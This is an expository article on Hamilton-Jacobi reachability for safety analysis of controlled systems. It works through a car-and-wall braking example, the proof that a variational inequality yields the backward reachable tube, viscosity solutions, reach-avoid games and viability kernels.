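# Hamilton-Jacobi Backward Reachable Tubes and Their Neural Approximations

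## What a backward reachable tube is

A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system will enter a specified region within a given time. In safety engineering, that region usually consists of failure states, such as two aircraft flying too close together, and the tube contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes such tubes by solving a differential equation. It applies to nonlinear systems and allows for worst-case disturbances, but the equation is usually solved on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Many researchers now train neural networks to approximate the solution instead.

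*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005), on which later work still builds, uses air traffic as its motivating example. The states to avoid are those in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally, the minimum separation the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. The tube around these states extends many miles in front of an aircraft and hardly at all behind, because aircraft always move forward. A second aircraft that enters the tube is cause for alarm even though the two are still legally separated.

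### States, inputs and the value function

A state, written $x$, is the list of numbers from which one can predict a system's motion, given its future inputs. For a car on a straight road it is a position and a speed. The dynamics

$$x' = f(x, u, d)$$

give the rate at which the state changes. The control $u$ is the input that a driver, an autopilot or a program chooses. The disturbance $d$ collects whatever they do not choose: wind, a badly known parameter, the other aircraft. Both stay within known bounds. A starting state, together with a control and a disturbance over time, determines a trajectory, which is the path the system takes through its states, and the horizon is the length of time over which one follows it.

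Nobody knows the disturbance in advance, so the analysis assumes the worst one and treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game. Under the usual rules, which Paudel and Borquez (2026) set out in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, the disturbance may depend on the control applied up to the present moment but not on later control, which gives the disturbance a slight advantage. Wind does not respond to a pilot, but Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the assumption covers every case, because one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for whatever the pilot does. This makes the analysis somewhat pessimistic, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that the pessimism can be excessive when the unknown quantity is a constant, since the game allows it to change abruptly from one moment to the next.

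The failure set is the set of states to avoid. A failure function $l(x)$ describes it, with $l(x) \le 0$ at states in the set and $l(x) > 0$ everywhere else. The usual choice is the signed distance to the set's boundary, which is negative inside the set. The smallest value of $l$ along a trajectory then measures how close the trajectory comes to failure. A trajectory fails if $l$ is zero or below at any time, even if it later leaves the failure set.

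The value function $V$ is that closest approach when both sides play as well as they can:

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{d(\cdot)} \, \sup_{u(\cdot)} \, \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(\xi(\tau)).$$

Here $\xi(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ on the trajectory that leaves $x$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the end of the horizon. The symbols sup and inf can be read as "largest" and "smallest", and $d(\cdot)$ is a rule for how the disturbance responds to the control. So $V$ is the smallest safety margin along the trajectory when the control is chosen to maximize that margin and the disturbance to minimize it. **A state is safe if $V > 0$ and unsafe if $V \le 0$.** The tube is the set of unsafe states.

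Conventions differ on whether states exactly on the edge, where $V = 0$, are safe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) count them as safe in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial that compares ways to compute safe sets. The same mathematics also applies when the region is a target to reach. In this version, which Park and Tu (2026) describe in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, the control and the disturbance swap roles, and the tube contains the states from which the system can reach the target whatever the disturbance does.

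### A car and a wall

Elementary physics is enough to work out one tube completely. A car closes on a wall at speed $v$, with distance $d$ left and brakes that can slow it at rate $a$. (In this example $d$ is the distance, and there is no disturbance.) The failure function is simply $l = d$, and the best control is to brake fully at once. The car then stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed while stopping is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/(2a)$ on the way. The states it cannot save are therefore those with

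$$d \le \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², that distance is 10 m. The value function is $V = d - v^2/(2a)$, provided the horizon is long enough for the car to stop. A car 14 m from the wall at that speed has $V = 4$ m, which is the gap left between the car and the wall if the driver brakes immediately. At 10 m the car comes to rest touching the wall, so $V = 0$, which counts as failure under the convention above.

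The tube also depends on the time horizon. In one second the braking car covers 7.5 m, so the one-second tube at 10 m/s extends 7.5 m from the wall. A car 9 m away is outside this tube but will still crash slightly later. At this speed the tube grows until the horizon reaches two seconds, the stopping time, and then stays the same. At 20 m/s it reaches its full length of 40 m at a horizon of four seconds.

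Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), a section of LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, works through the same problem with a unit braking rate, where the stopping distance is $v^2/2$. At zero speed, the collision region is just the obstacle. It grows quadratically with speed, on the side from which the vehicle approaches. A car that has already passed the obstacle is safe at any speed. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a five-variable model of a car on a race track, where the computed safe region shrinks away from the track's edges as speed rises.

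More realistic assumptions enlarge the tube. If the brakes deliver anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s² and the driver cannot know how much, the tube has to assume 4 m/s², which moves the boundary at 10 m/s from 10 m to 12.5 m. A one-second reaction delay has a larger effect, moving the boundary from 10 m to 20 m. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) derives a stopping distance in front of a stationary vehicle that includes an extra term proportional to speed, of the kind a reaction delay produces.

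When a wall blocks the whole road, braking is the only option. When the system can steer, the tube has a more interesting shape. *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) gives an example that can be checked by hand. A point moves to the right at unit speed and can move up or down at up to unit speed. There is a box 4 units tall ahead of it. A point level with the middle of the box needs two units of time to get past the top or bottom edge, so it must start more than two units away. A point nearer to one of those edges can start closer to the box. The tube is therefore the box plus a triangular wedge that extends two units in front of it. For a box 8 units tall, the wedge extends four units.

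The backward reachable set is related to the tube but contains only the states from which the system is in the failure region at *exactly* the end of the horizon. In this example, a point just in front of the box enters it almost at once and leaves the other side well before ten units of time have passed, so the tube for a horizon of ten includes that point but the set does not. Safety analysis needs the tube because a crash at any time within the horizon counts as a failure. (Some authors, including Mitchell and colleagues, call the tube a "reachable set".) Combining the sets for every shorter horizon does not recover the tube either. If one steering choice leads to failure only at one second and the only alternative leads to failure only at two seconds, the state belongs to the tube but to neither set.

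### Why work backward

A simulation run forward from a chosen start follows one trajectory, so it can reveal a failure but cannot rule out failures from untried starts and disturbances. Working backward from the failure set gives a result for every start at once. A backward tube also indicates, for each start separately, whether some control would avoid failure. Mitchell showed that, of the forward and backward sets and tubes, only the backward tube always does this correctly.

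His moving point example shows how the forward tube can give the wrong answer about safety. This tube contains the places that, whatever the control, at least one trajectory from the starting region visits. With a starting region 8 units tall and the 4-unit box three units beyond it, the tube overlaps the box, even though the point can avoid the box from every start. With a starting region 4 units tall and the 8-unit box, the tube stops short of the box, even though the point cannot avoid it from some starts.

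### Errors in the two directions

Every computed tube is somewhat wrong, and the direction of the error matters more than its size. Suppose an engineer overestimates the car's brakes, using 6 m/s² when the true figure is 5. At 10 m/s, the computed boundary is then 8.3 m from the wall instead of 10 m, so a car 9 m away is labelled safe but will crash. A state that is inside the true tube but labelled safe by the approximation is false-safe. If the engineer instead assumes 4 m/s², the computed boundary moves out to 12.5 m. The states between 10 and 12.5 m are then false-unsafe, and the car is kept out of them even though they are safe.

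The difference matters in a safety filter, which lets any controller act until $V$ is near zero and then switches to the control that raises $V$. In the car example, the filter leaves the driver in control until the last possible moment and then brakes fully. A filter built on the 8.3 m boundary brakes too late, and the car hits the wall at about 4 m/s. One built on the 12.5 m boundary only brakes earlier than necessary. Wang and colleagues therefore report the two error rates separately when they compare methods, and Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, describe false-safe errors as what a safety monitor exists to rule out. They also note that an ordinary trained network errs on both sides of the boundary, with no preferred direction. A low average error therefore gives little assurance of safety.

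A good approximation has to contain the true tube without being much larger. A tube that covers the whole state space has no false-safe states, but it is useless. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, had to guard against this degenerate answer when they trained networks to err on the cautious side.

Terms for misclassified states differ between papers. Givens and colleagues call an unsafe state labelled safe a "false negative", while *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) calls it a "false positive". The terms "false-safe" and "false-unsafe" avoid this ambiguity.

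Sensor error can cause false-safe verdicts even when the tube is exact. The theory assumes the state is known, but a real vehicle estimates it from noisy sensors. If the car is 9.5 m from the wall and its sensor reads 11 m, even an exact tube will wrongly classify the car as safe. Paudel and Borquez address this by including the estimate and its uncertainty in the state, which adds variables.

### Two questions

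So far the control has always been the best one available, and the tube has answered the question: *from which states can no controller avoid failure?* Often the controller already exists, and people want to know something else: *from which states does this controller fail?*

The answers can differ widely. A driver who only ever brakes at 2 m/s² and is travelling at 10 m/s will hit the wall from anywhere within 25 m, though a better driver could stop in 10 m. Another example is an automatic system that does nothing until the wall is 8 m away and then brakes as hard as it can. If it starts farther away than that, it always stops in time at speeds below about 8.9 m/s. At 10 m/s it always hits the wall, however far away it starts, because 8 m is too short a distance to stop in. Over a ten-second horizon, its tube at that speed extends to about 97 m from the wall.

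For the same dynamics, disturbances and horizon, the tube of a given controller contains the tube of the best possible one, because the given controller cannot save a state that no controller can save. From states that are only in the given controller's tube, that controller fails but a different one could keep the system safe. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction using invariant sets, which are regions that a system never leaves. A region is control-invariant if some control can keep the system inside it, and forward-invariant under a particular controller if that controller does keep it inside. Proving that a region is control-invariant therefore does not show that the installed controller is safe.

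When the controller is fixed, the formula for $V$ no longer involves a search over $u$, only over the disturbance. A trained neural network is a fixed controller because its output at each state is already determined, and the task is to check it. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) poses the problem this way for controllers that steer by camera images, with no disturbance, so each starting state has exactly one trajectory to examine.

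We found the car's tube with a line of algebra, but few systems allow that. Other tubes have to be computed, and there are very different kinds of evidence for trusting them. A mathematical proof can show that the equation has the right solution. Researchers can also test a method on the rare problems that can be solved exactly, check whether the result converges as the grid becomes finer, or count collisions in simulated trajectories. Statistical bounds can turn those counts into a limit on the probability of failure, and some methods check a condition at every state in a region. Ten thousand simulated drives can finish without a crash even when there is a small false-safe region, if none of them started in it.

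## The proof that a differential equation gives the tube

The formula for $V$ is hard to use directly because it requires searching over every way of using the control during the whole horizon and every way the disturbance could respond. A differential equation replaces that with a much smaller search at each state and moment, for the best value of the control against the worst value of the disturbance. Mitchell and colleagues proved in 2005 that the solution of such an equation gives the tube exactly.

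### The equation for the set

The backward reachable set is the easier case, because only the state at the end of the horizon matters. Let $W(x,t)$ be the final value of $l$ on a trajectory that starts at $x$ at time $t$, when the control maximizes that value and the disturbance minimizes it. The set consists of the states with $W \le 0$.

The derivation rests on dynamic programming, the observation that after any first move, the best continuation depends only on the state and time that the move leads to. Bellman applied the idea to control problems in the late 1950s and Isaacs to games in the 1960s, as Mitchell (2002), in *Application of Level Set Methods to Control and Reachability Problems*, his doctoral thesis, recounts. Over a short time $h$ the state moves from $x$ to about $x + h f(x,u,d)$, so

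$$W(x,t) \approx \max_u \min_d \, W\big(x + h f(x,u,d),\; t+h\big).$$

If $W$ is smooth, the right-hand side is close to

$$W(x,t) + h\left(W_t + \max_u \min_d \nabla W \cdot f(x,u,d)\right).$$

Here $W_t$ is the rate at which $W$ changes with time at a fixed state, and the gradient $\nabla W$ lists the rates at which it changes with each state variable. The product $\nabla W \cdot f$ is therefore the rate of change that comes from the motion of the state. Subtracting $W(x,t)$ from both sides, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero leaves

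$$W_t + H(x,\nabla W) = 0, \qquad W(x,T) = l(x),$$

$$H(x,p) = \max_u \min_d \; p \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

The Hamiltonian $H$ is the highest rate at which the control can raise the value against the worst disturbance. The computation starts from the known function $l$ at time $T$ and runs backward. The solution also gives a controller, since the best control at any state is the $u$ that attains the maximum in $H$.

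A one-variable example makes this concrete. A point on a line moves to the right at a speed that the control chooses between 1 and 2, so $x' = u$ with $1 \le u \le 2$, and there is no disturbance. The failure set is the interval $[0,1]$, and $l$ is the signed distance to it. With $s = T - t$ seconds left, the point can finish anywhere from $x+s$ to $x+2s$. The final $l$ is largest at one of those two ends, which gives

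$$W = \max\big(-(x+s),\; x+2s-1\big).$$

The equation holds on both branches. On the first, the slope of $W$ is $-1$, the best speed is 1 and $H = -1$, while $W_t = 1$. On the second, the slope is 1, the best speed is 2 and $H = 2$, while $W_t = -2$.

### Why the sets do not add up to the tube

In this example, a state belongs to the set for horizon $s$ if every possible finishing point lies in $[0,1]$, which means $-s \le x \le 1-2s$. For a horizon of half a second, the set is $[-0.5,0]$. For one second it contains only $x=-1$, and for longer horizons it is empty because the possible finishing points span a length greater than 1. The union of the sets for all horizons up to three seconds is therefore $[-1,1]$.

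The tube for a horizon of three seconds is $[-3,1]$. The point cannot stop or turn round, and even at its lowest speed it covers three units in that time, so from anywhere in $[-3,0]$ it must enter the failure set. If it starts at $-2$, it is inside the failure set from 1 to 1.5 seconds at speed 2, and from 2 to 3 seconds at speed 1. Every control takes the point through the failure set, but there is no single moment at which it is inside under all of them. Solving the equation for $W$ and then keeping the smallest value over all horizons would therefore give the union, which wrongly labels the states between $-3$ and $-1$ safe.

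In his comparison of forward and backward reachability, Mitchell attributes the gap between the tube and the union of the sets to the order in which the time and the control are chosen. For a set, the time is chosen first and the control can adapt to it, whereas for the tube the control is chosen first and a failure at any time counts. The gap disappears when the control tries to reach the region instead of avoiding it. With the same speeds, the point can reach $[0,1]$ within three seconds from exactly the states in $[-6,1]$, which is also the union of the corresponding sets.

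### The equation for the tube

For the tube, the lowest $l$ along the whole trajectory counts. Over a short step, that lowest value is either the present $l(x)$ or the lowest value from the next state onward:

$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_u \min_d V\big(x+hf(x,u,d),\,t+h\big) \Big\}.$$

The second term is again about $V + h(V_t + H)$. If $V < l(x)$, the worst moment is still to come, the second term has to equal $V$, and so $V_t + H = 0$ as before. If $V = l(x)$, no later moment is worse than the present one. The second term then cannot be below $V$, and $V_t + H \ge 0$. A single line covers both cases:

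$$\min\big(V_t + H(x,\nabla V),\; l(x) - V\big) = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. The failure function acts as a ceiling, or "obstacle", that $V$ can touch but never pass.

Mitchell and colleagues use a different form,

$$V_t + \min\big(0,\, H(x,\nabla V)\big) = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

The two forms agree if the dynamics and the failure set stay the same over time. A longer horizon can then only lower $V$, so $V_t \ge 0$. Where $V < l$, the first form gives $H = -V_t \le 0$, so $\min(0,H) = H$. Where $V$ stays equal to $l$, $V_t = 0$ and $H \ge 0$, so $\min(0,H) = 0$. The second form also shows directly that the tube never shrinks as the horizon grows.

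In the example of the moving point, $V = x - 1$ and $H = 2$ to the right of 0.5, where the point is already moving away from the middle of the failure set. Without the minimum, $V$ would rise as the horizon lengthened, and states inside the failure set would soon be classified as safe. The minimum prevents this by keeping $V$ equal to $l$.

If the failure set moves, only the obstacle form is correct. Suppose a truck runs over a parked car after one second and is far away at three seconds, the end of the horizon. The car cannot move, so $H = 0$, and the $\min(0,H)$ form leaves $V$ at its final, safe value. The obstacle form lowers $V$ to the low value that $l$ takes at one second.

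### The freezing argument

The short-step argument is informal. Mitchell and colleagues instead proved their theorem by turning the tube problem into a game with a known solution. In 1984 Evans and Souganidis had shown that the equation $W_t + H = 0$ gives the value of a game that counts only the final state. This result does not directly give the tube because, as in the example above, an evader can pass through the target before time runs out and end up outside it.

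The remedy is to let the pursuer, whose part the disturbance plays, stop the motion. The pursuer gets one more input, $b$, between 0 and 1, and the dynamics become

$$x' = b\, f(x,u,d).$$

The system moves at its normal speed when $b=1$, stands still when $b=0$, and moves more slowly in between. A real aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the proof first shows that the extra input does not let the system reach any state it could not otherwise have reached. Each trajectory of the new system visits the same states as a trajectory of the original system, in the same order, but it may take longer and may not get as far.

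The second step shows that the pursuer can win the freezing game from exactly the states in the tube. If a state is in the tube, the pursuer can force the original system into the failure set at some time. The pursuer can then freeze the motion on entry, which keeps the system there until the end and requires no knowledge of the future. Conversely, if the pursuer can always make the frozen system end in the failure set, the original system visits that final state at some time within the horizon, so the starting state is in the tube.

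The last step is to work out the Hamiltonian of the freezing game. For given $u$ and $d$, the pursuer chooses $b=1$ if $p \cdot f$ is negative and $b=0$ if it is positive, which gives $\min(0, p\cdot f)$. Taking the minimum with zero never reverses the order of two numbers, so one can do it after choosing $u$ and $d$ instead of before:

$$\max_u \min_d \min_{0 \le b \le 1} b\, p\cdot f(x,u,d) = \min\big(0, H(x,p)\big).$$

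The freezing game therefore has the equation $V_t + \min(0,H) = 0$, which completes the proof.

In the example, a point that starts at $-2$ with three seconds left can move at speed 2 and finish at 4, safely beyond the failure set. In the freezing game, the pursuer stops it at 0.5, where $l = -0.5$, whatever its speed. The same argument works for any level $c$, with $l - c$ in place of $l$, so the equation gives the correct $V$ everywhere, not just the correct boundary.

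In his thesis, Mitchell proved that every state with $V<0$ is in the tube and that every state in the tube has $V \le 0$. To handle states with $V=0$, he assumed that $V$ has no flat stretch at zero. The 2005 proof does not need this assumption. With or without it, treating states with $V=0$ as unsafe cannot leave out any state of the tube.

Mitchell and colleagues describe flaws in their earlier formulations. One, from 2000, applied the restriction to negative values of $H$ only inside the target set. The solution could then jump, which made it hard to compute accurately. Another did the minimization only after solving the equation. It ran faster but proved unsound for some problems in which the target set or the Hamiltonian is nonconvex. Other researchers had used the minimum time to reach the target. In the car example, a car at 10 m/s that starts 10 m from the wall touches it after two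 seconds, while one that starts slightly farther away never does. The minimum time therefore jumps from two seconds to infinity at the boundary one wants to find. It also doesn't measure how close a safe state is to danger, whereas $V$ varies continuously on both sides of the boundary.

There are other ways to derive the same result. Lygeros (2002), in *On the relation of reachability to minimum cost optimal control*, started from control problems whose cost is the minimum of some function over the horizon, and linked the equation for those problems to reachability. The journal version, *On reachability and minimum cost optimal control* (2004), contains what Mitchell and colleagues describe as a completely different proof for a single player. Kurzhanski and Varaiya also derived equations of this type from costs that are not sums over time. The theorem took its authors several attempts to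 formulate, so the agreement between independent proofs is some reassurance that it is correct.

### The car and the wall again

The braking formula found earlier by elementary physics should satisfy the equation. The state of the car is its distance $d$ and speed $v$, with $d' = -v$ and $v' = -u$, where the braking rate $u$ lies between 0 and $a$. For $V = d - v^2/(2a)$ the rates of change are 1 with respect to $d$ and $-v/a$ with respect to $v$, so

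$$H = \max_{0 \le u \le a}\left(-v + \frac{v}{a}\,u\right) = -v + v = 0.$$

The maximum is at $u = a$, which is full braking. $V$ does not depend on time, so $V_t = 0$, and $V$ never exceeds $l = d$. The formula solves the stationary equation $\min(H,\, l - V) = 0$, to which the variational inequality reduces once the tube has stopped growing.

When the horizon $s$ is too short for the car to stop, the value is $V = d - vs + as^2/2$. Then $V_t = v - as$ and $H = -v + as$, and their sum is again zero. At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and one second left, $V = d - 7.5$, which matches the one-second tube found before. The two formulas meet smoothly at the stopping time, $s = v/a$.

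A function can satisfy the stationary equation and still give the wrong tube. The constant function $V = -1$ satisfies it because its gradient is zero, so $H = 0$, and $V$ lies below $l$. But this solution makes every state unsafe, even that of a car standing still a kilometre from the wall. The condition $V = l$ at the end of the horizon rules it out. One therefore has to solve backward from $l$ until $V$ stops changing, which, according to the thesis, does not always happen. If $H$ approaches zero from below without reaching it, $V$ keeps changing forever, and the theorem may not hold for an infinite horizon.

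### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivations above treated the value function as smooth, but it usually is not. In the moving-point example, $W$ has a kink where its two branches meet. On one side of the kink it is best to go slowly and finish as far left as possible, on the other it is best to go fast and finish as far right as possible, and at the kink both plans are equally good. Such kinks can form even when $f$ and $l$ are smooth.

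One might ask for the equation to hold only where there is a gradient. This lets in wrong answers. Suppose a point can move left or right at up to 1 m/s, only the final state counts, and $l = -0.5$ at every state within reach. Failure is certain, so $W = -0.5$. The equation for this system is $W_t + |W_x| = 0$, where $W_x$ is the slope. Now consider the tent-shaped function

$$\hat W = \max\big(-0.5,\; -0.5 + s - |x|\big).$$

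At the end of the horizon, when $s=0$, $\hat W$ equals $-0.5$, as it should. On the flat parts, both terms of the equation are zero. On the sloping sides, $\hat W_t = -1$ and the slope is 1 or $-1$, so the terms cancel. But with one second left, the top of the tent is at $+0.5$, and every state within half a metre of the origin is classified as safe. The residual, the amount by which an approximate solution fails to satisfy the equation, is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it is undefined, so checks at randomly chosen states would almost certainly miss the problem.

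Viscosity solutions, which Crandall and Lions introduced in the early 1980s, exclude the tent. The definition replaces the missing gradient with the gradients of smooth functions $\psi$ that touch the solution at a point:

- If $\psi$ touches from above, then $\psi_t + H(x,\nabla\psi) \ge 0$ at that point.
- If $\psi$ touches from below, then $\psi_t + H(x,\nabla\psi) \le 0$ at that point.

The function $\psi = -0.5 + s$ touches the tent from above along its ridge. It has no slope in $x$, so $H = 0$, and $\psi_t = -1$, so $\psi_t + H = -1$ and the first condition fails. The kink in the moving point's $W$ points the other way and passes the test. For the tube, the same two conditions apply with $\min(0,H)$ in place of $H$.

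In his thesis, Mitchell calls this definition "neither particularly enlightening nor constructive". It is useful because theorems show that, under the conditions listed at the end of this section, there is exactly one viscosity solution, and it is the value function of the game. The name comes from an older method, which adds a small smoothing term to the equation, like the viscosity of a fluid, and then shrinks that term to zero. If the smoothed solutions approach a limit, the limit is the viscosity solution.

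*Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proves by contradiction that the value function passes both tests. If the first test failed at some state, one player could gain a definite amount over a short step, and the value at that state would have to be smaller than itself. The argument for the second test is the same with the inequality reversed.

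A function is a subsolution if it passes the test from above, which the tent fails, and is no higher than $l$ at the end of the horizon. A subsolution never exceeds the true value function, so the region where it is zero or below contains the true tube. This region may be larger than the true tube, but no state outside it is false-safe.

### Who moves first

The order of the maximum and minimum in $H$ determines whether the control or the disturbance can respond to the other's present value. Suppose $x' = |u-d| - 0.5$, with $u$ and $d$ both between $-1$ and 1 and failure at $x \le 0$. If the disturbance can respond to $u$, it lowers $x$ fastest by setting $d = u$. Then $x$ falls by 0.5 per second, so the two-second tube reaches up to $x = 1$. If the control can respond to $d$, it can always choose $u$ at least 1 away from $d$, so $x$ rises by at least 0.5 per second and the tube is no larger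 than the failure set.

Letting the disturbance respond to the present $u$ is the usual rule, introduced earlier, and the literature calls such a response a nonanticipative strategy. Mitchell and colleagues considered three alternatives:

- With open-loop inputs, each side fixes its whole plan in advance, which does not describe a vehicle that reacts to its surroundings.
- With anticipative strategies, the disturbance would know the control's future.
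- With state feedback, each side sees only the current state. This is the most realistic choice for the systems they study, but it is harder to turn into a differential equation.

Nonanticipative strategies give the disturbance all the information that state feedback does, plus the present value of $u$. The resulting $V$ is never higher than the value under state feedback, so any error from this choice makes the tube larger, which is the cautious direction.

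For many vehicles, the order makes no difference. According to an FAQ from Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab, state feedback is enough when the dynamics are separable, meaning that they are the sum of one term with the control and another with the disturbance. A car braking against a gust of wind is an example. The matching game above is not separable, because $u$ and $d$ appear inside the same absolute value.

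### Reaching a target and avoiding obstacles

When the region is a goal, the two sides swap roles and $H$ becomes $\min_u \max_d\, p \cdot f$. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is to minimize over an input if the region need only be reached for *some* choice of it, and to maximize if the region must be reached for *every* choice. The dangerous error is now a tube that is too large, because it contains states from which the system may never reach the goal.

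Many tasks combine the two, such as reaching a runway without hitting anything on the way. The states from which this is possible form a reach-avoid tube. Let $l \le 0$ describe the target, and let a second function $g$ be positive at forbidden states and zero or below elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues give each trajectory the score

$$\min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \max\Big\{\, l(\xi(\tau)),\; \max_{r \in [t,\tau]} g(\xi(r)) \Big\}.$$

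It is zero or below exactly when the system reaches the target at some time $\tau$ and has not been in a forbidden state up to then. What happens after arrival does not matter. The equation for the value now has two obstacles:

$$\max\Big\{\min\big(V_t + H,\; l - V\big),\; g - V\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \max(l,g).$$

The inner part is the earlier tube equation, and the outer maximum keeps $V$ from falling below $g$, so no forbidden state can count as a success. Both $l$ and $g$ may change with time. Earlier methods for moving targets and obstacles had to treat time as an extra state variable, which required far more computation.

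In one of their examples, a vehicle has a top speed of 0.5, and a square obstacle, 0.2 wide, moves down at speed 1. Directly below the obstacle is a triangle of states from which the vehicle cannot avoid it. The triangle's tip is about 0.17 below the middle of the obstacle's lower edge. The best escape from the tip is to move sideways and slightly downward, because retreating a little gives the vehicle more time to clear the corner.

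Freezing works here too. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, give the extra input to the control, which can stop the system once it has arrived, and obtain

$$\max\big\{g - V,\; V_t + \min(0,H)\big\} = 0.$$

If the system must be at the target at exactly time $T$, the same equation applies with $H$ in place of $\min(0,H)$. In the published version, Margellos and Lygeros (2011) explain that a new formulation was needed because the Hamiltonian in earlier ones could be discontinuous, in which case no theorem showed that the value function was a viscosity solution.

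Papers on reach-avoid problems differ in whether they give the information advantage to the control or to the environment. Margellos and Lygeros let the control respond to the present disturbance. If the system is not separable, the resulting set can include states from which a real controller, which lacks that information, would fail. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the advantage to the environment. Fisac and colleagues treat both cases and show that the set is never larger when the environment has the advantage. That case is the appropriate one for guaranteeing arrival.

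### What the theorem assumes

The theorem of Mitchell and colleagues requires the dynamics $f$ to be bounded and Lipschitz continuous in the state, meaning that a change in the state changes $f$ by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A starting state and a choice of inputs then determine a single trajectory. Without Lipschitz continuity there may be several, as with $x' = \sqrt{|x|}$, where a point that starts at zero can stay there forever or leave at any time. The theorem does not cover collisions that change a vehicle's speed instantly. It also requires the failure set to be closed and the failure function to be bounded and Lipschitz continuous. Because $f$ and the failure function must be bounded, the car example strictly needs a maximum speed and a cap on $l$.

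The inputs must stay within known, closed bounds but may jump between values at any moment. Margellos and Lygeros found that an underwater vehicle could reach its target from fewer states when the direction of the current could jump than when it could only turn gradually. Modeling the gradual turn required a fourth state variable. If the real disturbance exceeds its assumed bounds, or the real brakes are weaker than the model's, the theorem does not apply to the real system.

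The proof also assumes that the state is known. Sensor error can make an unsafe state look safe. It can also make a vehicle choose the wrong control, because the best control depends on the gradient of $V$ at the true state.

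## Viability and discriminating kernels

With the Hamilton-Jacobi theorem, one finds the tube by solving an equation for the function $V$. Viability theory gives the same boundary using only sets. One starts with all the allowed states and removes those from which a system cannot remain in the allowed set. Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed the theory from the 1970s on, for economics and biology as well as engineering.

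### Staying inside a set

Let $K$ be the set of allowed states, for example all states outside the failure set. Viability theory describes the dynamics by listing the velocities available at each state:

$$x' \in F(x), \qquad F(x) = \{\, f(x,u) : u \text{ is an allowed control} \,\}.$$

This is a differential inclusion, which allows any velocity in $F(x)$ at state $x$, whereas a differential equation allows only one. For the car, $F(x)$ contains the velocity $(-v,-u)$ for every braking rate $u$ between 0 and $a$.

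A closed set is viable if, from each of its states, at least one motion stays in the set forever. $K$ itself is usually not viable, since it includes cars that are a metre from the wall and moving fast. The theory therefore looks for smaller sets inside it:

- The viability kernel contains the states from which at least one motion stays in $K$ forever. It is the largest closed viable subset of $K$, and it may be empty.
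- The invariance kernel contains the states from which every possible motion stays in $K$. For the car these are the states with zero speed, because a moving car hits the wall if the driver never brakes.
- The discriminating kernel applies when there is also a disturbance. It contains the states from which the control can respond to every disturbance in a way that keeps the system in $K$.

Frankowska and Quincampoix note in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* that control theorists call viable sets "controlled invariant". This is the control-invariance property introduced earlier.

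Aubin and Frankowska's 1992 lecture, *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions*, opens with an example from economics. Consumption $x$ of a scarce good has to stay between zero and a cap. It grows by itself, and a price $p$ slows it down, but the price can only change at a limited rate. Suppose $x' = x - p$, the cap is 10 and the price can change by at most 5 per unit of time. If the price starts at zero, their formula gives $5(1-e^{-2})$, or about 4.3, as the highest initial consumption in the kernel. Raising the price as fast as possible from there brings consumption to the cap after two units of time, just as its growth reaches zero. The car that stops just as it reaches the wall is the same kind of boundary case.

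### The tangency condition

One can check whether a closed set is viable by looking only at the velocities available on its boundary. At a point $x$ of $K$, the contingent cone $T_K(x)$ contains the directions in which the state can set off without immediately leaving $K$. Formally, a direction $w$ is in the cone if

$$\liminf_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x+hw,\,K)}{h} = 0,$$

which means that some arbitrarily short steps in direction $w$ end much closer to $K$ than the length of the step. In the interior of $K$, every direction qualifies. On a smooth boundary, the cone contains the directions that point inward or along the boundary, and at a protruding corner it narrows to a wedge.

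The Viability Theorem states that a closed set $K$ is viable exactly when $F(x)$ contains at least one velocity in $T_K(x)$ for every $x$ in $K$. The theorem requires $F$ to be upper semicontinuous, with convex values and at most linear growth. Invariance requires all of $F(x)$ to lie in $T_K(x)$ for every $x$ in $K$. *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem* (Aubin, 1987) proves that this condition is sufficient if $F$ is Lipschitz continuous.

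In the car example, $K$ is the set $d \ge 0$. At the wall, a moving car has $d' = -v < 0$ whatever the driver does, so no available velocity is in the cone and $K$ is not viable. Now take the smaller set $d \ge v^2/(2a)$. At its curved boundary, the vector $(1, -v/a)$ points inward, and its product with the car's velocity is

$$-v + \frac{v}{a}\,u.$$

This is zero under full braking and negative otherwise, so one available velocity runs along the boundary and none points inward. The same expression appeared in the Hamiltonian $H$ for the car, and the tangency condition amounts to $H \ge 0$ on the boundary. Aubin and Frankowska cite a result of Quincampoix that a motion reaching the part of the kernel's boundary that lies inside $K$ cannot return to the interior and has to follow the boundary to remain viable. A car on the curve therefore has to brake fully until it stops.

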